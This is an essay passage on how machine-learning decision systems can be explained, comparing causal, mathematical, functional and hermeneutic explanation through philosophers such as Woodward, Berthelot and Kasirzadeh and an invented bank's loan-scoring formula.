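# Functional and Hermeneutic Explanations of Machine-Learning Systems

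## What it means to explain an algorithmic decision

Banks, welfare offices, employers and courts use computer models when they decide who gets a loan, a benefit, an interview or bail. An algorithmic decision system is a trained model together with the rules, people and institution that turn its output into a decision. Most methods in explainable AI, the field that studies how to explain such models, look for the inputs or internal parts that caused a given output. Social scientists look for causes too, but they also give functional explanations, which explain a custom by what it does for a group, and hermeneutic (interpretive) explanations, which explain an action by what it means within a practice. It is an open question whether these two kinds of explanation can make an algorithmic decision intelligible to a given audience.

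### From a trained model to a decision

The models behind such decisions usually come from supervised learning, in which a developer starts from past cases with known inputs and results. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, divides the process into a system in the world, a dataset sampled from it, a function from inputs to outputs that approximates the pattern in the data, a model that computes the function, and an optimisation procedure that sets the model's parameters. In lending, the system is the population of borrowers, and the dataset is a record of old loans and who repaid them. The optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters until the function's predictions differ as little as possible from the recorded outcomes. The developer keeps some of the old loans out of training and tests the finished function on them, because a function that merely reproduces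 its training cases is of no use to a lender.

An algorithm's output is often just a number, which people must turn into a decision. At a bank, for example, people choose a threshold, decide whether an employee may overrule the score, and write the letter to the applicant. Pégny and Ibnouhsein (2018), in *Quelle transparence pour les algorithmes d'apprentissage machine ?*, warn against forgetting these people. They point out that many algorithms only automate procedures that clerks used to carry out by hand, and that loose talk about decisions made by technology can hide political and legal questions much older than the technology. In their view, an algorithm can no more be racist than an aircraft engine can, although its use can certainly have racist effects.

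### A refused loan

Take an invented bank with a model small enough to check by hand. It computes

score = 0.5 × income in tens of thousands − 1.0 × missed payments − 0.9 × recent address changes

and lends at 0.9 or above. Suppose that the three weights came from training on old loans and that the bank's managers chose the threshold. An applicant has an income of 40,000, one missed payment and one recent move. The score is 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the bank refuses.

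Why did it refuse? Changing one fact at a time gives three answers:

- With no missed payment the score is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the bank lends.
- With no move the score is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, and the bank lends.
- With an income of 56,000 the score is 2.8 − 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.9, which just reaches the threshold, and the bank lends.

"Because you missed a payment", "because you moved" and "because you earn too little" are all correct, in the sense that the lender would have approved the loan if that one fact had been different. But they would read very differently in a letter to the applicant. The first sounds like a reproach and the second like bad luck, while the third identifies something that might change, although the applicant would need to earn another 16,000 a year.

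The problem gets worse if one asks which factor mattered most. Listing the terms of the sum gives +2.0 for income, −1.0 for the missed payment and −0.9 for the move, so income appears to be the only factor in the applicant's favour. Yet a higher income is also one of the three changes that would have secured the loan. An explanation can also come from outside the applicant's file. If the managers had set the threshold at 0.1, the same person with the same record would have received the loan.

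### What one explains, and with what

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. Räz's working definition is that a scientific explanation answers a question of the form "Why is it the case that...?" In his example, the explanandum is that a window shattered, and the explanans is that someone threw a rock at it. This is a causal explanation, meaning that it cites factors whose alteration would have changed the outcome, an idea that the interventionist theory of causation makes precise. Räz adds that some explanations are structural, statistical or mathematical and do not rest on causes. He treats his definition as a first approximation, because people also ask for explanations of how something happens.

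The same event can supply several explananda, or things to be explained. If someone asks why *Adam* ate the apple, the answer might be that nobody else was there. If they ask why Adam ate the *apple*, the answer might be that the alternative was pie and he is on a diet. Räz applies this old example to machine learning. A person may ask why they got a certain prediction, and a full answer would in principle cover the whole history behind it, including the training data. They may also ask why they got a refusal rather than an approval from this model, or which inputs close to their own would have led to an approval.

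That last question sounds the most practical, but answering it requires a measure of closeness, to determine whether a clean payment record is closer to the applicant's actual situation than an unchanged address or than 16,000 more in income. The formula provides no such measure. The weights are the only common unit for the three quantities, and they measure each quantity's effect on the score, not how hard it is to change.

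Räz rejects the view, held by some writers, that every explanation is contrastive, meaning that it answers the question "why this rather than that?". His counterexample is a plain request to explain the output of a simple model, such as a linear one with few variables. The invented bank's model is of this kind, so the bank could give the applicant the whole formula. Räz adds that someone who only wants an output explained may still need an explanation that draws on the model's parameters or training.

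### The procedure and the single output

Pégny and Ibnouhsein distinguish the intelligibility of a procedure, which means grasping it as a whole, from the intelligibility of its outputs, which means grasping the result of one particular run. They use "intelligibility" for what designers can understand and "explicability" for what the general public can, but the distinction between procedure and output applies to both audiences. In their example, a person asks why a welfare office refused a benefit. A good answer is one line saying that the benefit is for couples with more than two children. This gives the person something to appeal against, without a course on the legal foundations of social security that they do not want.

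According to Pégny and Ibnouhsein, such a short answer can be adequate, even though the rules behind it fill volumes, because ordinary bureaucratic procedures have two properties. They are compositional, meaning that a decision can be broken into smaller ones, as in a chain of "if... then... otherwise", and elementary, meaning that the smaller decisions are simple enough for anyone to follow. An official can therefore explain by extract, picking out the few steps that matter. The official leaves out rules that never applied, such as the clauses on foreign nationals when the claimant is French, and rules that applied but made no difference, such as those on nationality when the obstacle is that the claimant is single.

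Scores are harder to explain by extract, because every term contributes to the total. Pégny and Ibnouhsein mention American credit scores and the points system that the city of Paris uses for social housing, and they think explanation by extract still works for both. An applicant can still be told, "your score will rise if you apply again next year". The invented loan suggests a complication, though. In the benefit case, one rule was enough for a refusal, but the loan applicant would have passed with only the deduction for the missed payment or only the one for the move. An extract that names just one of them is true but leaves out a deduction that was necessary for the refusal.

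Suppose a bank uses a more complex model and refuses credit because the square of the customer's age multiplied by their weight exceeds a limit. One can still break this procedure into steps, but the steps no longer make sense to the customer. Pégny and Ibnouhsein argue that with some deep neural networks, one can neither break the procedure into steps nor make sense of its parts, and the search for an explanation leads back to the training process. They discuss the first fatal crash of a self-driving car, in 2016, after which an audit found that the autopilot could not tell the white side of a trailer from a bright sky. The audit explained the failure, but fixing it would probably mean changing the training data. Pégny and Ibnouhsein compare this kind of explanation to answering a citizen's complaint about an absurd ruling with an account of the politics that produced the law. The citizen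 learns where the absurdity came from but gets no justification for the ruling and no grounds to contest it.

Full disclosure does not solve the problem. Pégny and Ibnouhsein say that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency, and they repeat an example from the computer scientist Gilles Dowek. The product of 12,345,679 and 36 is 444,444,444. Anyone can check the multiplication line by line and still not understand why the answer consists entirely of fours. Similarly, the refused applicant could have the formula, check the arithmetic, and still reasonably ask what moving house has to do with repaying a loan.

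In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) list two questions that the subject of a decision is likely to ask, apart from any legal right to an explanation. These are "Am I being treated fairly?" and "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" The three changes to the loan file answer the second question but hardly help with the first. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that explainable AI covered only one or two small branches of the study of explanation in philosophy, law, psychology and the social sciences. They argued that most of its methods produce simplified approximations of a complicated model, which are useful to an expert who knows where they fail but misleading to a layperson who does not. They also cited a 2017 finding by Miller and colleagues that no paper on a curated reading list for the field drew on social-science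 research about explanation. They proposed explanations that are contrastive, selective and open to dialogue. Even so, they thought people were asking the field for at most an account of causal relations between the variables in a model, which leaves out functional and hermeneutic explanation.

### Explaining and understanding

The idea that human affairs call for a different kind of explanation is old, and German philosophers gave it its classic form. Mantzavinos's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Hermeneutics*, describes a dispute over the terms *Erklären* (to explain) and *Verstehen* (to understand). John Stuart Mill held that human actions are continuous with the rest of nature and that the social sciences, like physics, can discover lawlike regularities. Wilhelm Dilthey thought that actions differ from natural events because they are meaningful, so the human sciences need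 a method of their own.

The later philosophers Wilhelm Windelband and Heinrich Rickert shifted the dispute from what the sciences study to the kinds of knowledge they seek. Windelband contrasted the search for general laws with an interest in the singular case, and Rickert asked how general concepts could capture an individual thing without merely treating it as an instance of a law. Max Weber wanted to combine the two approaches and spoke of *verstehendes Erklären*, or explanation through understanding.

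The division between explanation and understanding was less sharp than people often remember. Franck (1994), in *Les explications causale, fonctionnelle, systémique, structurale et dialectique sont-elles complémentaires?*, points out that Dilthey never wanted to deprive the human sciences of explanation. Dilthey made the weaker claim that the human sciences, unlike natural science, could not do without understanding. He even gave the history of those sciences the task of finding the systems of causes behind its facts. So, at least for Dilthey, one can appeal to understanding and still look for causes.

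Mantzavinos thinks the dispute rests on what he calls the method-object argument: a method has to suit its object, so if the object has meaning, the method must be able to deal with meaning. (The argument has its own difficulties, including the hermeneutic circle, in which one understands the part through the whole and the whole through the part.) The argument could go either way for the loan. If the object is only the weighted sum, which has no beliefs or intentions, there seems to be nothing to understand in Dilthey's sense. But an algorithmic decision system also includes people's decisions that a late payment counts as "missed", that a new address is worth recording, and that 0.9 is good enough.

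Hamel (2021), in *Qu'est-ce qu'expliquer en sociologie ?*, argues that sociology's material is awkward for a science because the people it studies already have an account of what they are doing. Sociology therefore becomes an "explanation of an explanation", a phrase Hamel takes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. To find out what being a university student consists in, for example, one has to ask students. In the case of a loan decision, the developers, the loan officers and the applicant can all give accounts of what they are doing, although the formula cannot.

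Hamel also quotes the French politician Manuel Valls's complaint that to explain is already to want to excuse a little. This conflates explaining a practice with justifying it. An account of why a bank distrusts people who move may be accurate without showing that the bank is right to distrust them.

### Berthelot's schemes of intelligibility

The French sociologist Jean-Michel Berthelot thought that a choice between two options was too poor to describe what social scientists actually do. In *L'intelligence du social* (1990) he took well-known works apart to see how each one connects the thing it explains with whatever explains it. He called the resulting patterns schemes of intelligibility. By his definition, which Grossetti (2011), in *A propos de L'intelligence du social*, quotes, a scheme is a set of operations for placing facts within a system of intelligibility, and so giving a reason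 for them or explaining them "in the non-restrictive sense". Every scheme has the form A ρ B, where B is the explanandum, A is the explanans, and ρ is the relation between them. There are six, and they differ in ρ. Castellanos Obregón (2013), in *El diseño metodológico y los esquemas de inteligibilidad*, sets out the formula for each; in plain words they come to this:

| Scheme | How A makes B intelligible | A social example |
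|---|---|---|
| Causal | B depends on A and varies with it | Durkheim's study of suicide, which relates suicide rates to social conditions such as religion |
| Functional | B belongs to a system and has effects that the system needs | Merton on the Hopi rain ceremony, which brings no rain but gathers a scattered group |
| Structural | B gets its significance from its place in a set of oppositions | Kinship attitudes, where affection, reserve and respect mark different relations by contrast |
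| Hermeneutic | B is a sign, and A is what it expresses | A totemic animal, which is also the ancestor of the clan |
| Actancial (from "actor") | B results from what many actors do in a situation, and then acts back on it | Weber on Protestant believers whose work and thrift helped to form capitalism |
| Dialectical | B comes out of two terms that are inseparable and opposed | Marx on capital and labour |

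Berthelot uses "structural" to describe something like a code, in which a handshake means what it does because it is neither a hug nor a nod. The word is also commonly used for explanations that cite the positions and constraints a society imposes on people, for instance the fact that tenants move more often than homeowners. This second sense applies most directly to lending.

According to Grossetti, who worked with Berthelot and read the first draft of the book, hardly anyone has applied the typology, and he himself tried only once. He objects that the actancial category covers so many schools of sociology that he doubts it is a single scheme. He would keep the relation between A and B as one of five dimensions, which also include the kinds of entity a theory admits and the scale at which it works.

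Berthelot held that each scheme has its own logic, which cannot be reduced to the others, and that mixing them, as real studies do, weakens what is specific to each. Franck raises a different objection, that the schemes fit inside one another, with the causal in the functional, the functional in the structural, and the structural in the dialectical. If he is right, a functional explanation of the loan refusal would contain causal claims that one could test like any others.

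Neither objection undermines the observation that respected works of social science connect A and B in ways other than cause and effect, but it is less clear what that observation proves. Berthelot defines explanation in a non-restrictive sense, which is partly why his list includes the hermeneutic scheme. A critic who wants a narrower sense of "explanation" can accept the whole table and reply that some of its rows describe something other than explanation, perhaps something valuable.

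Accepting several kinds of explanation also raises the worry that anything will count as one. Berthelot (2008) tries to address this worry in *Perspective générale*, a text reprinted after his death. He gives the example of a person behaving very strangely, which might be explained by spirit possession, a hormonal disorder, hysteria or chemical poisoning. He rejects the radical relativist view that each explanation holds within its own context and that nothing can decide between them. He grants that people who believed in possession could have good reasons, since exorcism sometimes worked. But people can compare contexts, and when they do, some explanations turn out to reach more general mechanisms while others lose credibility, as possession largely has. He also rejects the opposite view, that one theory will eventually absorb all the rest. He adopts three conditions for any scientific enterprise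 from the philosopher Gilles-Gaston Granger: it must aim at a reality, try to describe and explain that reality, and be concerned with how to validate its claims.

Those conditions are a fair standard for a functional or interpretive account of the refused loan. A functional account might be that the penalty for moving protects the bank against borrowers it could not later find. An interpretive one might be that lenders read a change of address as a sign of an unsettled life, whereas this applicant moved to be nearer to work. Both go beyond the formula, and both could be false, since the bank may never have lost track of a borrower and its staff may attach no meaning to an address.

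Durkheim, in a passage Franck quotes, warned that showing what a fact is useful for does not explain how it arose. Following that warning, one might say that the arithmetic already explains the refusal and the rest is commentary. What would a functional or an interpretive account add to "0.1 is less than 0.9", and would it count as an explanation?

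## Causal explanation and the mathematical alternative

Many researchers would say that we fully explain the refusal by naming the entries in the applicant's file that caused the score to fall short of 0.9 and saying what the score would have been without them.

### Interventions on a loan file

The philosopher James Woodward gave this view its most exact form in *Making Things Happen* (2003). For Woodward, an explanation of Y in terms of X must meet three requirements. Its general claims must be at least roughly true. They must imply the actual value of Y when X has its actual value. And for some other value of X, they must correctly give the different value that Y would take if someone intervened to change X. An explanation that cites the missed payment passes, since the score is 0.1 with one missed payment and 1.1 with none. An explanation that cites the applicant's age fails, because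 the formula has no term for age, so changing the age would not change the score.

Much depends on what counts as intervening. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, quotes Woodward's four conditions, which are easy to check on the loan. Suppose an employee overwrites the field for missed payments, typing 0 where a credit bureau had supplied 1. This is an intervention if:

- the typing causes the field to read 0;
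- the field no longer depends on anything else, such as the bureau's report;
- the typing affects the score only through that field; and
- the typing is statistically independent of anything that affects the score by another route, so the employee does not, for instance, make the change only in the files of high earners.

These conditions are why an intervention can reveal more than past records. Suppose applicants who moved once have, on average, 0.5 more missed payments than applicants with the same income who did not move. The movers' average score will be 1.4 lower (0.9 for the move and 0.5 for the missed payments), and someone reading the records could attribute the whole difference to moving. Changing only the address field changes the score by 0.9, which is that field's own effect.

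The result also depends on whether one intervenes on the file or on the applicant's life. Suppose the applicant missed the payment because the bill went to the old address. If the applicant had never moved, neither deduction would have applied and the score would have been 2.0. Setting the address field to zero leaves the missed payment in place, so the score is only 1.0. The 1.0 is correct as a description of the model, and the 2.0 as a description of the world its inputs come from.

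### The model as an experimental subject

Causal questions about a model are unusually easy to answer because a researcher can run the same applicant's data through it twice, changing one detail, and compare the outputs. No hidden factor can affect the comparison as long as the model stays fixed, returns the same output for the same input and allows unlimited queries. A doctor, by contrast, cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, and so never sees what would have happened otherwise.

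Some philosophers conclude that interpreting models is entirely a causal inquiry, with good reason, since the popular methods describe how a model's output depends on its inputs, which is what Woodward wanted from an explanation. Feature-attribution tools such as LIME fit a simple weighted sum to a complicated model's behaviour near one case, to estimate how much each input contributed. Counterfactual methods search for the closest input that would have led to a different output. Rule lists state conditions that are enough to produce a given output.

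But none of them can show whether moving house makes people more likely to default. The address field might predict defaults only because people often move after losing a job, in which case the move itself doesn't cause the default. To find out, the bank would have to study borrowers rather than query the model, and would face the usual difficulties of social research.

The emphasis on causes also came into explainable AI through Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in artificial intelligence*, which collected findings about explanation from philosophy, psychology and the social sciences. Miller acknowledged that non-causal explanations exist but left them out because he thought they pose different challenges. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, quotes the passage as evidence of a gap in the field and finds the same restriction in Mittelstadt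 and colleagues. Miller was mostly interested in everyday explanations of single events. The restriction probably matters little there, because people who ask why they didn't get a job, for example, usually want to know what made the difference.

### Looking inside the network

Changing the inputs shows what a model responds to, but not how it gets from input to output. This is a serious gap with neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, transforms it and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, and nobody plans what any particular neuron will do.

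In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) want researchers to study trained networks as biologists study organisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what the parts of a trained network do and how they work together. Kästner and Crook call this the network's "functional organisation", a phrase that suggests more than a list of causes. They think that explaining outputs one at a time will never produce an understanding of the whole system.

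One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method could have highlighted the label, but it would not have shown why the written word counted for more than the visible apple. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

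Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each neuron in the early layers, the researchers synthesised an image that activated it as strongly as possible, and they sorted the neurons into families by what these images contained. Some neurons seemed to detect curves. The researchers then followed the connections backwards from these neurons, layer by layer. They found that the first layers detect simple edges, and that later layers combine the edges into lines and early curves, and then into full curves.

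The idea that the neurons detected curves in general was still a hypothesis. They might have detected only a few familiar curved objects. The researchers tested them with artificial shapes and found that the neurons responded to curves whatever the colour or fill. They then rebuilt the circuit, setting the weights by hand according to their description, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, yet a few English sentences describe what it does.

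It is hard to imagine better evidence for a causal explanation of part of a network. But this explains how a network detects curves, which is far from explaining why someone did not get a loan. Kästner and Crook accept that the research is slow and expensive, and that it will not predict every effect of using a model in a particular social setting. They are more confident that it can deal with large networks. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but they point out that nobody needs to inspect each one, because the same patterns recur many times within a network and researchers can describe the patterns instead. They consider it an empirical question how far any given network can be broken down into understandable parts.

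### Four older theories of explanation

According to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, nobody has to wait for this research, because theories that philosophers of science developed long ago already apply to neural networks. They discuss four:

- In a deductive-nomological explanation, one deduces an event from a law and some particular facts. A steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close.
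- An inductive-statistical explanation makes an event probable without guaranteeing it, as when a doctor explains a case of breast cancer by a mutation that raises the risk.
- A causal-mechanical explanation traces physical processes and the points where they interact. Noise-cancelling headphones work because one sound wave meets another that is its inverse.
- A new-mechanist explanation describes the entities and activities that regularly produce something, as a textbook diagram of protein synthesis does.

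None of these theories limits how long an explanation can be. A conclusion that follows from one law also follows from a hundred smaller laws that jointly entail that law. Erasmus and colleagues infer that complexity can make an explanation hard to understand but cannot stop it from being an explanation. To explain a network's classification of a mammogram deductively, one would list every weight and connection along with the pixel values, then calculate the result. By that standard, the bank's formula and the applicant's file fully explain the refusal, and a formula with a billion terms would do so just as well. Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's theory aside because it favours deeper or more satisfying explanations, and they consider depth and satisfaction irrelevant to whether something can be explained.

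Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, calls their thesis trivial if "the explanation" just means whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone can describe it, and false if the thesis means that someone can always write down a true explanation. Páez argues that one cannot verify which parameters a deep network is using, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This seems wrong for anyone who has the model, since they can read the weights from the file even if the training data don't single out one set. The objection is fair only for people without access to the model, who include most people refused a loan.

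His point about laws is better. Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive-nomological theory, insisted that a law must be general and not a summary of particular facts. A description of a trained network is a long list of particular facts about one product built for one purpose. The loan formula is general in that it covers any applicant, but it applies only to one bank's lending, and only until the managers replace it. Deducing the refusal from the formula shows that the bank followed it, which the applicant probably never doubted.

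Páez also rejects the statistical version. He argues that saying a reliable cat detector will probably label a picture of a cat correctly only repeats that it is reliable. He adds that Erasmus and colleagues switch, without saying so, from explaining why the network gave this output to explaining why its outputs are generally accurate. Against the two causal theories, Páez says that talk of signals passing between artificial neurons is "purely analogical", since only numbers pass between them. Real causal processes occur in the computer's circuits, but the same calculation can use different circuits on different runs, so describing the electronics would not help explain the output.

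Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), accepts everything that Erasmus and colleagues say about their four theories but objects that they left out a fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationist theory. On this theory, a good explanation derives many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument, which must be strict enough that they do not fit just anything. Newton's laws are the model case because a few principles explain the motion of planets, tides and cannonballs. By contrast, explaining a network that grades the density of breast tissue requires an enormous number of premises, one for each weight, and yields conclusions only about breast tissue. Complexity therefore does count against explanation on Kitcher's theory, and Prasetya recommends asking in what sense AI systems are explainable, rather than whether they are.

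Erasmus and Brunet replied that networks are explainable in a way that should satisfy unificationists too, and that interpretability methods can supply the unification. The curve circuit gives them some support. Prasetya allows that the weights could be derived from a smaller set of principles, and the researchers who rebuilt the circuit by hand had found something close to such a set for one small part of one network.

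### Can anyone intervene on a deep network?

A more radical objection is that Woodward's test cannot be applied to deep networks at all. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), argues that these networks are too entangled for anyone to change one part without changing others, and that causal explanations of them therefore fail.

Grimsley starts from two experiments on attention. An attention layer assigns a weight to each element of the input, such as each word of a text, and many researchers had treated a high weight as a sign that the word was important to the output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace examined a network that scores film reviews from 0 for very negative to 1 for very positive. For one review, the attention layer gave a high weight to the word "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for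 a low score. Jain and Wallace then altered the weights to emphasize "was" instead, and the score stayed the same. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith deleted many of the most highly weighted attention nodes, and Grimsley reports that this did not change the output either.

If the output is the same whether the attention weights point to "waste" or to "was", it is hard to see how they could explain it. Grimsley agrees with that conclusion but not with the argument for it. He compares the experiments to a study of diet and long life that fails to control for income. A proper intervention would change one part of the network while holding the rest fixed. He grants that researchers can do this with the attention weights, but thinks it impossible for the remaining nodes, because the value of each one "cannot be disentangled" from the values of the others. If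 the intervention is impossible, nobody can know what would have happened, and Woodward's theory cannot provide an explanation without that knowledge.

A small example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a very small network that has one hidden neuron, h. The neuron adds the missed payments to the recent address changes and subtracts 1, and its value is 0 if the result is negative. The network then computes

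score = 0.5 × income in tens of thousands − 0.6 × missed payments − 0.5 × recent address changes − 0.8 × h

For the same applicant h is 1, and the score is 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.1, as before. If we set h to 0 and leave the applicant's file unchanged, the score rises to 0.9 and the bank lends. The value of h normally depends on two inputs, but we can still set it directly, and the change affects the score only through h. Under Woodward's second condition, an intervention breaks the link between a variable and its usual causes, so dependence between nodes is not the obstacle to intervention that Grimsley seems to think it is. If h fed into further neurons, their values would change too, but those changes would be effects of the intervention and would not invalidate it.

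Researchers do the same in large networks. Kästner and Crook cite Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who test hypotheses about what a part of a network does by systematically manipulating it. Kästner and Crook claim that in artificial networks one can perform "any conceivable experiment with arbitrary precision". Brain scientists can't experiment with comparable freedom or precision. Even the attention experiments count against Grimsley, because it is a causal result that a change makes no difference to the output.

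Part of his worry remains. In the small network, h is never 0 for an applicant with one missed payment and one move unless someone forces it, so the experiment creates a state that no real applicant could produce. We may learn little about ordinary decisions from such states. It was also easy to say that h stood for a missed payment and a move in the same file, whereas in a large network researchers can change any neuron and still not know how to describe what they have changed.

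Kästner and Crook discuss the worry that researchers may lack the right concepts for what a network has learned. They answer that scientists often have to invent concepts for unfamiliar things, and that Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea of a recurring motif from systems biology. Still, their main example covers only the first five layers of one image classifier. Fully explaining a large model's mechanisms is much harder than successfully intervening on one of its parts, but Grimsley's argument works only if such interventions are impossible.

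### Explanations from mathematics

Grimsley hoped that non-causal explanations would do better, though he rejects as rationalisations any plausible stories that ignore what the network did. A usual example of a non-causal explanation is that a mother cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 3 does not divide 23. Another is that nobody could walk through the old city of Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved that such a walk requires either no places or exactly two places where an odd number of bridges meet, and Königsberg had four. His proof explains the walkers' failure better than any amount of information about their routes would.

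Similar facts hold for the bank's original formula. Suppose no applicant with two missed payments and an income below 58,000 has ever received a loan. Someone could explain each refusal separately by the entries in the file and might never notice that none of these applicants could have reached a score of 0.9. Half their income, in tens of thousands, is less than 2.9, two missed payments take off 2.0, and address changes can only lower the score further.

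Kasirzadeh has done most to find a place for such explanations in AI. The 2019 paper arranges explanations in five levels, from the mathematical structure of the model down to comparisons with individual cases. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, revises this into six kinds. Three concern the design of the system and three concern the features of a particular case. Applied to the refused loan, they look like this:

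| Kind | What it cites | For the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The choice of features and of how to measure them | The bank describes a person by income, missed payments and moves |
| Training data | The size and make-up of the past cases | The old loans included movers who did not repay |
| Mathematical and optimality | The learning method and the quantity it minimises | These weights gave the smallest error on the old loans |
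| Correlational | An association between a feature and the output | Applicants who have moved tend to score lower |
| Causal | A feature on which the output depends | With no move the score would have been 1.0 |
| Example-based | A similar case with a different result | An applicant with the same income and one missed payment, but no move, got a loan |

Kasirzadeh regards these six as complementary and does not think every applicant needs all of them. The top half of the table is the most valuable part of the scheme, because most technical methods start from a finished model and don't cover how people built it.

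The top half is less clearly non-causal. Kasirzadeh's main argument for including a system's design is that a different design could have produced a different outcome, which is Woodward's test for a cause. If the bank had told its developer to minimise a different kind of error, the weights might have been different and the applicant might have got the loan. The same reasoning applies to one of Kasirzadeh's own examples, the crash of a Boeing 737 Max 8 that killed all 189 people on board. An automatic stability system relied heavily on a single sensor, the sensor failed, and the system kept pushing the nose down. Boeing could have used a second sensor, so the design could have been different, unlike the fact that 23 is not divisible by 3. The algorithm's poor design therefore belongs in any explanation of the crash, but as one of its causes.

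### Models as mathematical objects

Buijsman used Woodward's causal framework in 2022, but he now makes the bolder claim that machine-learning models are mathematical objects and that, strictly speaking, nothing inside them causes anything. A developer fits a function to data, and people want that function's behaviour explained. The model is also software, which is distinct from any computer that runs it. The bank can install its formula on ten machines and still have one formula. Causes operate in the machines, and the formula determines what they should output. If a faulty chip makes one of them output 1.1 for our applicant, that machine has made a mistake, because the formula still gives 0.1.

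Buijsman wants to keep nearly all the explanations discussed so far, even though the preceding point might seem to rule them out. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four conditions and finds that the rest still makes sense. One can change an input in a way that cuts it off from everything else and affects the output only through the function. The output depends on the input, and the function depends on the training data. When facial-recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin, developers traced the gap to training sets made up mainly of light-skinned faces, and more representative data reduced it. For Buijsman this is an explanation by counterfactual dependence, an account of how one thing would have differed if another had, with no claim that either is a cause.

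Mathematical dependence seems to run in both directions. Given a score of 0.1, one missed payment and one move, anyone can calculate that the applicant's income is 40,000, yet the score does not explain the income. Equations lack the direction that causes have. Some philosophers reply that the score usually isn't enough to work out the inputs, since many different files could give the same score. Buijsman is not satisfied with this reply, because counterfactual tools can pick out a single closest file for any desired score once someone has chosen a measure of closeness.

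Buijsman's own solution relies on the fixed order of an algorithm's steps. The computer reads the income before it calculates the score, so overwriting the score doesn't change the income. He says we can rely here on the direction of causation in the machines that run the model. That works, but it brings back the causes he had excluded. The applicant also asked about a refusal, not the value of a function. The refusal happened on a certain day, when a machine produced a number and someone sent a letter. Even if Buijsman is right about the function, the refusal had causes, including the missed payment.

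Buijsman's view is most convincing for facts that no particular run of a model could change. His example comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), who proved that certain definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose that more women than men carry a disease, and that a test estimates each person's risk. Outside a few special cases, the estimates must be systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, or the average estimate must differ between healthy women and healthy men, or between female and male carriers. A bank faces the same conflict when it estimates risk for groups of borrowers that default at different rates. The theorem explains why the bank's developers keep failing to satisfy all of the definitions at once, and there is no step in the code that they could correct. Buijsman admits that his appeal to the order of steps does not help here, and accepts that different mathematical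 explanations may get their direction from different sources.

### From the mathematics to the world

Grimsley favours mathematical explanation but also states its main difficulty. Someone who asks how a classifier tells strawberries from bananas is asking partly about the fruit, which a complete account of the calculations would leave out. In the Königsberg case, the diagram clearly corresponds to the city, with a line for each bridge, but the numbers inside a deep network have no such obvious counterparts.

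Buijsman's link between a model and the machines that run it does not answer this, since it connects the function to computers, not to fruit. His discussion of training data is more useful. The face-recognition example connects the function to the world through the photographs that developers collected, and one can do the same for the loan. The weight on address changes is −0.9 because, among the bank's old borrowers, those who had moved repaid less often than others with the same income and payment record. This fact about people gives the applicant something to dispute, since the old loans may date from a recession, or the borrowers who had moved may have been students.

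Kasirzadeh's representational explanations concern an earlier step, the decision about what to record. Before anyone could fit a weight to address changes, someone at the bank had to decide to include a field for them on the form, and to count a move across the street and a move across the country both as 1. One can call that decision a cause of the refusal, since without the field the score would have been 1.0, but an applicant who hears this will want to know what the field is for.

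## Functional explanation: what a system is for

The address field could have four kinds of function at once. The bank's developer might say that it helps to predict defaults (a purpose). The engineer who maintains the software might say that it lowers some applicants' scores (a role function). A statistician might say that it stayed in the formula because predictions on the old loans were worse without it (a selected function). A sociologist might say that it saves branch staff from arguments with customers, although nobody added it for that reason (a social function).

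A functional explanation explains something by what it does for a larger system or by the purpose it serves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives as examples the claims that kidneys have the function of eliminating waste from the blood and that the purpose of monogamy is to preserve the family. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, say that sociologists still rely on such explanations but avoid the word "function", which has a bad reputation in their discipline. They trace much of the confusion about functional explanation to two different questions, "why is it there?" and "how does it work?". If someone uses a knife to tighten screws, that is now what the knife does, but it isn't why people make knives.

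### The purpose someone had in mind

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, imagines someone pointing at the upright of a sundial and asking why it is there. The answer is that it casts a shadow on the dial and so shows the time. Cummins accepts this as a genuine explanation because it gives the maker's reason for putting the upright there. Strictly speaking, the maker's belief that it would cast a useful shadow explains its presence, rather than the shadow itself. If the "upright" were a piece of stone that fell onto a mosaic when a building collapsed, it would not be there because it casts a shadow, even if local people had told the time by it for centuries.

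The developer of a model has to state a purpose with unusual precision. Before training starts, the developer must choose a training objective, the quantity that the optimisation procedure will minimise or maximise. Anyone with access to the code can read this objective. For the invented bank, it might be the average squared difference between predicted and recorded repayments.

The objective may still differ from what the bank wants. Suppose the bank earns 500 on each repaid loan and loses 5,000 on each default, and that out of 100 similar applicants, 90 would repay and 10 would default. A model trained to make as few mistakes as possible would approve all 100, because it would then be right about 90 of them. The bank would earn 45,000 on the repaid loans and lose 50,000 on the defaults.

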